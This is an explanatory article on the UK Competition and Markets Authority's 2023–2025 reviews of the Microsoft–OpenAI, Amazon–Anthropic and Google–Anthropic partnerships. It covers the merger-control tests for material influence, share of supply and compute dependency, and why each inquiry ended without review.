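# The UK merger inquiries into Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic

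## UK merger law and the CMA's early interest in AI partnerships

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the UK's competition regulator, and its work includes reviewing mergers that might leave British customers with higher prices, worse products or less choice. Between December 2023 and March 2025 it examined three partnerships between a large cloud company and an AI developer: Microsoft's with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Before it could ask whether a partnership harmed competition, the CMA had to decide whether the partnership counted as a merger under UK law. In all three cases it decided that the partnership did not, and ended the inquiry.

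The CMA found that none of the three deals qualified under UK merger law, for different reasons. The Amazon deal fell below the law's size tests. Google, in the CMA's view, had not gained enough influence over Anthropic. Microsoft had plenty of influence over OpenAI, but it had held that influence since 2019, and the CMA did not believe that it had since grown into control. The CMA's phrase for this outcome is "found not to qualify", although press reports often say that it "cleared" the deals. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) states that such an outcome "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

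| Partnership | Invitation to comment | Formal launch | Decision | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 8 December 2023 | 4 March 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 15 April 2025 |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 24 April 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 27 September 2024 | 17 October 2024 |
| Google–Anthropic | 30 July 2024 | 24 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 24 December 2024 |

Most of these dates appear on two CMA case pages, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) and *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on partnerships between Microsoft and Mistral AI* gives the first two dates for Amazon.

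The formal launch date in the Microsoft case looks odd because it is only one day before the decision. Nearly all the work in that case took place in "pre-notification". SCL's *CMA seeks views on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024) explained that the CMA uses this stage to gather what it will need for a formal review. The legal deadline for a first decision is 40 working days after the formal launch, so the CMA could study Microsoft and OpenAI for 15 months without approaching the deadline.

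### What a cloud company and an AI developer exchange

OpenAI and Anthropic make foundation models, which are large AI models trained on vast amounts of data that people can adapt to many tasks. Training and running these models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and most developers rent this computing capacity ("compute") from a cloud company. Developers also need money and a way to reach business customers, many of whom already buy from the same few cloud companies.

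Amazon's deal with Anthropic is typical of these partnerships. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and another $2.75 billion in March 2024, through notes convertible into non-voting shares. Amazon's cloud arm became Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips to build future models. Anthropic offers its models on Bedrock, the AI model service for Amazon's cloud customers, and licenses them to Amazon for its own products. Amazon also gained a right to consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues. The compute, distribution and licensing terms were non-exclusive. Microsoft, by contrast, was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute until January 2025, and it held an exclusive licence, with some carve-outs, to OpenAI's intellectual property.

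None of these partnerships was a takeover. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, more than any other investor, but had no right to appoint a director. *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*, a survey of the CMA's AI cases by the law firm Linklaters, likened the arrangements at most to a minority stake.

Control would come mostly from the developer's dependence on its partner. Suppose a developer rents all its chips from one cloud company and wants to sell its best model through a rival cloud. The supplier has no vote on that decision, but it provides the chips and perhaps the next round of funding, and the developer's managers know this when they make their plans. A merger ends the independence of two businesses by putting them under one owner, and a partnership of this kind might partly end it through a supply contract.

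### The test in the Enterprise Act

The CMA can review a deal only if it is a "relevant merger situation", as defined in section 23 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*. Two enterprises must have ceased to be distinct, the deal must meet a size test, and if the deal has already gone through, the CMA must act within a time limit.

Two enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or common control. Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, the ability to materially influence the other company's commercial policy. "Policy" here means how the company runs its business in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and reach commercial aims. The next level is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice without owning a controlling interest. The highest is a controlling interest. Roughly, an investor has material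 influence if it can veto a plan and de facto control if it can choose the plan. The CMA accepts that no "bright line" separates the two, and that material influence can be weak or strong.

The CMA looks for influence in shareholders' votes, board seats, supply contracts and debt. An investor with less than 25% of the shares may still be able to block special resolutions if the other shareholders rarely vote. A lender may have influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company drops a policy. The CMA may also consider whether a company would avoid some strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor. An investor that has never used its leverage can still have material influence, because the legal test is what the investor is able to do.

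If an investor with material influence over a company later gains de facto control, that counts as a new event. The two enterprises can cease to be distinct a second time, and the CMA gets another chance to review the deal. The Microsoft–OpenAI inquiry depended on this rule because the deadline for reviewing the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 had long passed.

A deal must also meet at least one size test. Parliament changed the thresholds with effect from 1 January 2025, and the amended section 23, in *Part 3 Mergers*, has three tests instead of two.

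| Test | In force in 2024 | From 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Target's UK turnover is over £70 million | Target's UK turnover is over £100 million |
| Share of supply | The businesses together supply or buy at least 25% of some description of goods or services in the UK, and the deal increases that share | The same, and at least one of the businesses has UK turnover over £10 million |
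| Hybrid | No such test | One business has at least a 33% share and UK turnover over £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK |

For completed mergers, the CMA applies the new figures where completion took place on or after 1 January 2025.

The share of supply test gives the CMA far more discretion than the turnover test, which is simple arithmetic. The CMA may choose how to describe the goods or services, and it may measure shares by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". (The government proposed in January 2026 to replace this discretion with a closed list, according to The Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom*.) However, the deal must increase the share, so the test is not met when a large company buys a company in a line of business where it has no presence. The hybrid test can cover such deals because it requires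 no overlap. It depends on the large company's own size, and the other company needs only a UK legal form, some activity in the UK or a customer there.

Finally, the CMA must refer a completed deal for in-depth investigation within four months of the deal taking place, or of the CMA learning the material facts, whichever is later. The law allows extensions in some circumstances. The CMA can therefore still review a deal years later if the parties kept it quiet.

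### How a case begins

*Mergers* (2025), the CMA's guide for businesses, explains that notifying the CMA of a merger is voluntary and that companies may do so before or after completion. If they doubt that the rules cover their deal, they can send the CMA a five-page briefing paper in the hope that it will take no further action. The CMA's mergers intelligence staff also look for deals that nobody has reported.

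Those staff can open a case only if there is a "reasonable chance" that an investigation would satisfy the test for an in-depth review. The test is met if the CMA finds that the deal is or may be a relevant merger situation, and that it has caused or may cause a substantial lessening of competition, the harm UK merger law exists to prevent. In phase 1, the formal first stage, the CMA decides whether there is a realistic prospect of that harm. A stricter standard applies only in phase 2, the in-depth review, where an independent group of three to five people decides the case and can block or unwind the merger as a last resort.

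The thresholds in the early stages of a UK merger inquiry are deliberately low. On jurisdiction, the CMA asks in phase 1 whether it "is or may be the case" that a relevant merger situation exists. To drop any of the three partnerships at that point, it had to reject even the possibility that such a situation may exist.

### The foundation-model papers of April 2024

The CMA had published one general report on foundation models, in September 2023, when it invited comments on Microsoft and OpenAI that December. Its tone had hardened by 11 April 2024, when its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in Washington, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns," as the CMA reported. Hogan Lovells' *UK CMA publishes AI Foundation Models Update Paper* (2024) records that the CMA published an update paper the same day and a longer technical report on 16 April.

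The CMA's update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The CMA accepted that such deals are a normal way to finance technology companies, that they can help competition, and that independent developers may be unable to succeed without them.

The risk it named was that partnerships could reinforce or extend the market power that the largest firms already had. A firm that is strong in cloud services or office software might use an investment to "quash competitive threats", even ones that might never materialise. The CMA listed features that would worry it more:

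- one party has power over an input that developers need, such as compute
- the models are highly capable
- one party has power in markets where businesses use the models
- one party gains influence over how the other develops or deploys its models

Only the last of these has much to do with control. The other three concern how much damage a partnership could do, which the CMA considers under the Enterprise Act only if the deal first meets the tests for control and size. The CMA anticipated this problem. It wrote that some arrangements might fall outside the merger rules but still be harmful, and that companies might have structured some of them to avoid the rules. It planned to review more deals to find out which ones the rules covered. Thirteen days later it invited comments on three: Amazon–Anthropic, Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral AI, and Microsoft's hiring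 of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI.

### Mistral and the dependency test

The Mistral case was the easiest and the first to finish, on 17 May 2024. Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. Microsoft got no board seat and no special voting rights. Any influence had to come from the deal's commercial terms, under which Mistral committed to use Microsoft's Azure cloud and to offer its main commercial models there.

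The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) states that a compute supply or distribution agreement may confer material influence if it makes the developer dependent on its partner, and if that dependency lets the partner materially influence the developer's commercial policy. Signs of such influence include exclusivity that "locks in" the developer and terms that limit its commercial freedom, such as restrictions on how it makes money from its intellectual property.

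Mistral showed neither. Azure accounted for a fairly modest share of Mistral's contracted compute, and Mistral had used other cloud companies before. Its models were also available on Amazon Bedrock, the data platform Snowflake and Mistral's own service. Neither agreement required Mistral to get Microsoft's consent before acting.

The reasoning drew more attention than the result. Crofts (2024), in *Microsoft-Mistral deal escapes UK review due to lack of 'dependency'*, called the decision remarkable for its unusually detailed framework. Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, reported that it had made some technology companies uneasy. Hirst thought the test was so vague and broad that it put almost any investment under suspicion.

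That complaint seems partly right. The CMA gave no figure for how much compute from one supplier is too much, and many start-ups depend on a supplier. But under the test, dependence matters only if it gives the supplier influence over the developer's commercial policy, and a developer can guard against that by spreading its purchases and sales across several companies, much as Mistral had. A better reason for caution is that no court had endorsed the test. As Linklaters noted of the AI cases generally, an unchallenged decision shows only how the CMA views its own powers. The CMA later used the test in the Google–Anthropic and Microsoft–OpenAI decisions.

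### Inflection: a merger without a purchase

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. It did not buy the company, which kept its chatbot, Pi, and carried on under new management. Microsoft argued that this was not a merger because employees had resigned and accepted job offers individually, as they can in a free labour market.

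The CMA disagreed. The Act defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it need not be a company. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the UK Supreme Court held that the test is whether the buyer acquired a working combination of assets or only what it could have got by hiring staff and buying equipment separately on the open market. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA reasoned that AI products quickly become outdated without the people who develop them, so the team is the core of the business. The team and its know-how would have been enough on their own to count as an enterprise, and the licence strengthened the case.

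The CMA made full use of the flexibility of the share of supply test to show that the deal was large enough to review. It counted UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25%, of which Inflection contributed between 0% and 5%. Microsoft's share included visits to ChatGPT, which the CMA treated as a Microsoft product because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI.

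Having established jurisdiction, the CMA assessed whether the deal would harm competition and found no realistic prospect that it would. It cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. Pi had a very small share of UK visits and had not managed to build or keep a large following. Its selling point was emotional intelligence, which competitors did not see as much of a threat, and they could copy its features if users came to value them. Inflection had also begun to offer its models to businesses, but none of the potential customers who had looked at them could name a feature that made them more attractive than established rivals' models.

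## Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic, April to December 2024

Amazon and Google had more ordinary dealings with Anthropic than Microsoft had with Inflection. They invested in the company, rented it computing capacity and sold access to its models. The CMA sent Amazon and Anthropic an enquiry letter on 8 April 2024, about two weeks before it invited public comments, and what it learned in that inquiry prompted it to look into Google as well. By late November the CMA had dropped both cases on different grounds, without deciding whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic.

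### The arguments about Amazon

In May 2024 six civil-society groups, with a seventh in support, asked the CMA for a full phase 1 investigation of Amazon–Anthropic and of Microsoft's deals with Mistral and Inflection. Their submission, Article 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), argued that large technology companies had structured these deals to avoid scrutiny and that the CMA should unwind any that proved anticompetitive. Foxglove, a British campaign group that signed it, accused Microsoft and Amazon of "pretending not to call the shots".

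On Amazon, the groups pointed to Anthropic's reliance on one "primary" cloud provider for its most important work, the apparent requirement to use Amazon's chips, the early access that Amazon's cloud customers would get to some features, and Amazon's $4 billion investment. They thought this might amount to exclusivity in practice. Even if Anthropic was free to use another cloud company, it might never do so because moving would be too expensive or its software would not run well elsewhere.

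That is a sensible way to think about dependence, but the contracts were secret, and the submission often uses words like "apparent" and "seemingly". The groups needed the CMA to find out whether they were right, since it can compel companies to hand over documents. They also wanted it to examine the partnerships under the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits anticompetitive agreements whether or not one company has gained control of another.

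The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, took the opposite view. CCIA (2024) argued that Amazon was buying a minority stake with no exclusivity, and that Bedrock would sell Anthropic's models alongside rival developers' models. It said that treating such investments as mergers would make it harder for young companies to raise money. It also argued that the deal was too small to review. According to CCIA, the two companies overlapped only in developing foundation models, where the CMA had identified over 300 competitors, and there was no credible report that Anthropic might otherwise have entered the cloud business.

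The figure of 300 developers is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few of them could still have nearly all the users. The point about cloud services is much stronger, because the share of supply test requires the deal to increase the share, and Anthropic sold no cloud services, the area where Amazon was strongest.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, defended the part of the deal that the groups liked least. In its *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Amazon-Anthropic Partnership* (2024), it argued that Amazon could tune its chips to its customers' AI work while Anthropic tuned its models to the chips, giving both something faster and cheaper than either could build alone. That may well be true, and it bears on whether the deal was good for competition. But it also strengthens the case that the deal gave Amazon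 control over Anthropic, because a model tuned to Amazon's chips is harder to move off them.

When the formal inquiry opened in August, RTÉ's *UK probes Amazon partnership with AI firm Anthropic* reported the companies' responses. Amazon said the collaboration raised no competition concerns and did not meet "the CMA's own threshold for review". Anthropic said it was an independent company and promised to cooperate.

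### Why the Amazon case ended

Amazon had argued that its partnership with Anthropic did not meet the threshold for a merger investigation. The CMA agreed on 27 September 2024, announcing that the partnership met neither of the size tests then in force.

The CMA had several terms to weigh in considering whether Amazon had control over Anthropic. Amazon's $4 billion investment carried no voting rights, and the commercial agreements were all non-exclusive. But Anthropic had made a long-term commitment to offer future generations of its models on Bedrock, and the two companies were going to develop Amazon's next chips together. Amazon also had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management, and could raise concerns about significant business issues.

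According to the summary that the CMA published in September, Amazon also had the right to be told first of any potential change of control over Anthropic, in time to make a counteroffer. The full decision of 17 October has a blank at the same point, with a general note that the CMA deleted confidential material at the companies' request. The right is not a veto, but it might deter some companies from bidding for Anthropic, because Amazon would hear of the bid and could top it.

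The CMA wrote that compute agreements, distribution agreements and consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence. It noted that Amazon had consistently denied having such influence. The CMA did not decide the question, because the deal was too small for it to review either way.

Anthropic did not meet the turnover test because its UK turnover in its last financial year, 2023, was not above £70 million. The CMA withheld the actual figure. Sales of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not count because Anthropic launched it in June 2024.

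On the share of supply test, Amazon and Anthropic told the CMA that they did not reach 25%. The CMA used information from the two companies and from third parties to try various descriptions of the goods and services that both companies supply, and various ways of measuring shares. It "has not found a basis on which the share of supply test is met". The decision gives none of these descriptions or shares, so outsiders cannot check the finding that decided the case.

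By contrast, in its Inflection decision three weeks earlier, the CMA named its measure, UK visits to chatbot websites, and gave a range for Inflection's share. That case also suggests why Amazon's came out differently. The CMA could count ChatGPT's enormous audience towards Microsoft's share, but Amazon had no comparable chatbot. Amazon's large share was in cloud services, where Anthropic added nothing. This explanation is plausible, and CCIA had argued much the same, but the Amazon decision does not confirm it.

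Hervé writes on the web page *CMA clears Amazon’s partnership with Anthropic after phase 1 review* that the share of supply test "was passed". This is probably a slip for "was not met", which is what the CMA found. Read literally, it would mean that the companies had reached 25% and the deal was large enough to review, but the same sentence concludes that no relevant merger situation existed. Hervé's team at the consultancy CRA, working for Amazon, supplied estimates of the shares.

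ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* reported that Amazon welcomed the CMA's decision "acknowledging its lack of jurisdiction". Amazon's wording describes the outcome more accurately than the headline's "clearance". Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, was also careful in describing it. He said in a LinkedIn post, quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, that the CMA had considered material influence but had not needed to reach a conclusion.

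### Google's side letter

Google had backed Anthropic for longer than Amazon. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google had bought non-voting shares in Anthropic in several rounds and lent it money through notes convertible into more of those shares. Google also supplied Anthropic with compute, including its own TPU chips and Nvidia's, and distributed Claude on Vertex AI, its counterpart to Bedrock, both on a non-exclusive basis.

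The CMA redacted the size of Google's stake in Anthropic, but US court filings made it public in 2025. Data Center Dynamics, citing The New York Times, reported that Google owned 14%, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seats or board observers.

Some of Google's rights were in a side letter, a private agreement that supplements the main contracts. Google and Anthropic first signed one in October 2022 and the latest version in August 2024. The letter allowed Google to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and it contained at least two other rights that the CMA withheld. The CMA first heard of these rights through the Amazon inquiry on 18 April 2024, the same day Amazon disclosed its own.

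The CMA has a four-month limit on reviewing completed deals. The press had covered Google's investments widely in 2023. Even if the four months had started on 18 April 2024, they would have ended in August, before the formal inquiry opened on 24 October. If they started with the August 2024 version of the letter, the CMA had until December.

The law firm Weil concluded that the CMA had used the unpublished letter to restart the time limit, and warned that any partnership with a private side agreement could now face a late review. In its decision, the CMA gave the dates without making that argument or ruling on the time limit, but it is hard to see why else it would have included them. Weil's further claim that the letter's contents seem not to have been material to the result goes too far, because the letter contained the consultation rights, which the CMA examined at some length before deciding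 that they were not enough.

### Looking for Google's influence

The CMA went through every route by which Google might have influenced Anthropic's commercial policy, and then considered them together.

Google had no voting rights or board seats at Anthropic, and its notes would convert only into non-voting shares. The CMA also asked about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. As far as Anthropic knew, no trustee had ever worked at Google.

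The CMA thought Google's consultation rights alone were unlikely to give it material influence over Anthropic. A large investor that can require managers to discuss important decisions with it may have influence without a vote, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want Anthropic to do different things. The CMA also found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

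The CMA next considered Google's expertise, because shareholders may follow the lead of one that knows far more about the business than they do. Google was strong at nearly every stage of the AI business, but so was Amazon, and most of Anthropic's other shareholders were sophisticated investors or had technical knowledge of their own.

The CMA then applied the dependency test from the Mistral case to Google's role as a supplier. It found that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on anyone. Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Anthropic sold its models directly and through Bedrock as well as through Vertex AI, and it kept raising money from a range of investors. None of the agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting.

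Having two rival backers counted in Anthropic's favour because it weakens any threat either can make. If Google disliked one of Anthropic's plans and hinted that it might supply fewer chips, Anthropic could take the work to Amazon, which competes with Google in cloud services and would be glad to have it. Google would lose a customer and some of the value of its stake in Anthropic. Both sides would know this beforehand, so the hint would have little effect.

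However, neither company could immediately replace the other, and software written for one company's chips must be adapted to run on another's. The CMA said that non-exclusivity does not rule out material influence by one supplier, "or both", so it also reviewed a large volume of internal documents. It found extensive contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly technical discussions about carrying out the compute and distribution agreements.

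The legal test is what Google was able to do, so the absence of emails in which Google pressures Anthropic is only indirect evidence. But the CMA also looked at whether Anthropic's managers scaled back their plans to suit Google, which internal documents should show. It called this evidence "not determinative", which seems about right. Together with the lack of votes and the presence of Amazon, it makes the finding on Google fairly convincing.

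The CMA decided Google's case on the question of influence. It also considered whether the deal might meet the share of supply test, given that Gemini and Claude were two of the leading models in the world, but this time it left that question open. *UK Clears Alphabet's Partnership with Anthropic of Competition Concerns* (Jackson, 2024) gave Anthropic's low UK turnover as the second main reason for the outcome. It cannot have been, because a deal needs to meet only one of the size tests, and the CMA had not ruled out the share of supply test.

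### Whether Amazon had influence

| | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Role in compute | Primary cloud provider | A major supplier, but not the main one |
| Material influence | Left undecided | Not acquired |
| Turnover test | Not met | Not met |
| Share of supply test | No basis found for 25% | Left undecided |

WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025) draws the same contrast between the two suppliers. Some of the reasoning about Google also applies to Amazon. Amazon's notes, too, converted only into non-voting shares, which strategic partners still mainly held when Anthropic filed to go public, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If Amazon's expertise offset Google's, the reverse was also true. Anthropic could also move work to Google if Amazon became difficult.

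Google's influence over Anthropic looked weak partly because Amazon supplied more of Anthropic's compute. Amazon was the primary supplier, and a developer that loses its primary supplier may have to postpone its next model, rather than just find some more chips. Amazon also had the joint chip work and the chance to outbid a buyer. The civil-society groups therefore had a better case on Amazon than the Google decision might suggest, though it was far from proved. The CMA published nothing on whether Anthropic's managers deferred to Amazon, and that evidence could have supported either side.

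The companies spoke as if the question were settled. Google told Jackson that Anthropic was free to use several cloud providers "and does". After the Google decision, the East Anglian Daily Times quoted Anthropic as saying that its partnerships and investors did not diminish its independence. Anthropic had used almost the same words about Amazon in September, but the CMA had agreed with that statement only in Google's case.

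Others thought the wider concern remained after both cases. Josh Mesout of Civo, a smaller cloud company, said in Computer Weekly's *CMA clears Google over Anthropic partnership* that dependence on a handful of large firms could still stifle innovation. Weil, which doubted that the CMA's concerns had much substance, expected some to see the decisions as a missed chance to explain when a partnership might harm competition in other markets. The CMA could hardly have done that in a formal ruling on deals it had no power to review. It could have said more about Amazon's influence over Anthropic, as it did about Google's, but chose to keep its reasoning shorter.

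The CMA could review either partnership again. It wrote that it had no jurisdiction over Google's partnership "in its current form", and its turnover finding on Amazon was based on a single year's sales. If new terms gave either company more control over Anthropic, the CMA could open a new case.

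## Microsoft–OpenAI, November 2023 to April 2025

By the end of this inquiry, nobody disputed that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, whereas Google's influence over Anthropic had been in doubt. The CMA was too late to review the material influence that dated from 2019, so the only question left was whether it had since grown into de facto control.

### Two missed openings

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, the CMA's mergers intelligence staff did not think the deal merited an investigation. The AI sector was young, and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK, so it could not have met the turnover test. The share of supply test would also have been difficult to meet, so the CMA might have had no power to act.

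The CMA had a second, better opportunity to investigate in January 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI under new agreements running to 2030. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier. Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on 1 February. The CMA again declined to investigate, because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that. It seems to have decided this without seeing the companies' internal documents. When it did get them, some of its evidence of Microsoft's "considerable influence" came from the period just before the companies signed those agreements.

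### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI was then a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit parent, whose board could dismiss the chief executive. At the start of November 2023 the board's six members were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

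On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired Altman to lead a new AI lab. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft confirmed the next morning that it would hire any who wanted to come, and that evening OpenAI announced Altman's return. On 29 November Toner and McCauley left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it. Microsoft also gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board.

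On 8 December, the CMA invited comments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the same day that the observer on OpenAI's board was "the only thing that has changed" (Fortune, 2023). A spokesperson added that Microsoft "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was simply entitled to a share of its profits.

Seven civil-society groups gave the CMA a very different account in January 2024. Article 19's *Submission to CMA on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024) said that Microsoft's pressure and job offers had "effectively forced the OpenAI board to back down". The groups noted that Germany's competition authority had decided two months before these events that it would need to re-examine the partnership if Microsoft's influence grew, and they thought it now had. Foxglove, one of the seven, went further in *Microsoft’s “partnership” with OpenAI*, claiming that Microsoft had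 then appointed an almost entirely new board.

After reading both companies' internal documents, the CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Altman's dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft. Afterwards Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors and dealt mostly with Altman and his colleagues. The CMA accepted that without Microsoft's support Altman "may not have been reinstated", but OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition and threatened to resign. Microsoft gave its views on the new board through Altman, and its role "was not decisive". The CMA redacted the text that follows.

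These accounts differ less than they appear to. Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat to resign much stronger, but it would have mattered little if they had been happy to stay. "Forced" is too strong if it means that Microsoft did this alone, though "influential" somewhat understates its role because its support may have been indispensable.

A bigger gap in the groups' argument is that helping to save a chief executive is not the same as running the company. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did, which would be unlikely if it controlled OpenAI. The groups might have made a stronger case from the aftermath. Later directors would know what had happened to those who opposed Altman while Microsoft backed him, and might be more careful with Microsoft's interests. The CMA did not address this possibility in its published reasoning.

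More evidence about the new board came out in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire reported on a text thread from 21 November 2023 in which Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's executives. Smith thought Summers "too risky a proposition". Altman said he would accept Summers to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by asking to call Summers that night. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He said that the board could have ignored him and that Altman had started the discussion. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later joined the board.

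The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not deciding who controlled OpenAI under UK merger law. The texts mostly support the CMA. Microsoft gave its views through Altman, and Summers got his seat despite Smith's doubts. But the texts also show Microsoft vetting directors of a non-profit for links to its competitors, which is much more involvement than the CMA's phrase "indirectly consulted" suggests.

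### What the companies told the CMA

Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. The admission carried little risk, because the CMA could no longer act on influence that old. Microsoft denied having de facto control and cited OpenAI's partnership with Apple, among other evidence, as evidence of OpenAI's independence.

OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had either level of control. It said that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety and commercial work. Its submission of 23 September 2024 was very different. In the CMA's published account, it described Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs", but the CMA redacted both the description and the names of the inputs. According to the unredacted text, OpenAI gave examples of how Microsoft had used these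 "potential levers" and wanted some change, also redacted, while still honouring the bargain Microsoft struck when it first invested.

The CMA does not explain why OpenAI changed its account. At the time, OpenAI was looking for new investors and more compute, and it was planning a corporate restructuring. In October it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use a right over that restructuring (also redacted) to gain more influence. A company in a negotiation has an obvious reason to tell a regulator that the other side is too powerful. Neither company was a neutral witness, but OpenAI's later account could still be true, and the CMA found support for parts of it in internal documents.

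### Investment and governance

Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI were modest and had shrunk. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right. Its remaining rights were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor.

Microsoft's funding was a more important source of influence. The CMA redacted the sizes of Microsoft's investments in 2021 and October 2024, though Quartz (2026), in its report on the Musk trial, put the 2021 investment at $2 billion. Internal documents showed that Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had in some instances used its position as the largest funder to influence OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA gave two examples, one from before the 2023 agreements and one from a Microsoft strategy paper of August 2023, but redacted the substance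 of both.

By early 2025 Microsoft's position had weakened. It had given up its board observer in July 2024, and the non-profit's board had grown from four members to ten, nine of whom held no executive post at OpenAI. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a credit facility from a group of banks. Microsoft also took part in the round, but OpenAI had shown that it could raise large sums elsewhere.

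### Compute and the changes of January 2025

OpenAI depended on Microsoft most for compute. Microsoft had been its exclusive supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly, and the CMA concluded that this gave Microsoft a way "to exert significant pressure". A redacted factor involving Microsoft had also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA had described this kind of dependency in the Mistral case but had not found it in the Google–Anthropic case.

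On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced looser terms. It would have a right of first refusal over new computing capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere only what Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States.

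Much of the partnership stayed the same, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build the models into their own software. Microsoft (2025) stressed in its announcement that this exclusivity, its access to OpenAI's intellectual property and the revenue sharing would all continue to 2030.

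The CMA wrote that the new terms had "important limitations" and "may" reduce Microsoft's ability to put pressure on OpenAI. Even with them, it found that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence. Yet in its summary, the CMA cited these changes as a particular reason for finding no control, and Thurrott's *UK CMA Clears Microsoft Partnership with OpenAI* inferred that they had triggered the decision. This suggests the case was closer before January 2025, though the CMA did not say so.

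### Licences and the Apple deal

Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property excluded some technology related to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. OpenAI kept the right to use its own technology, but both companies faced restrictions on how they could sell it, some of which involved consent. Early in the inquiry, both companies appear to have played down the consent provisions, though the CMA redacted what they said. The CMA then found "numerous instances" of something in internal documents, but redacted what it was.

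In the first example, from the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company seems to have built its product using OpenAI's API without OpenAI's help. Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. The account of what happened next is partly redacted, but Microsoft "seems to have been content" for OpenAI to make the deal. In the second half of 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue a third opportunity, about which nothing else is public.

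The Apple deal is weak evidence of OpenAI's independence, although Microsoft relied on it. Microsoft may have been content with the deal, in which case it doesn't show whether OpenAI could have gone ahead over Microsoft's objection. The launch of ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 is better evidence. By Microsoft's own account, OpenAI aimed the product directly at Microsoft's business customers, which it probably would not have done if Microsoft had determined its policy.

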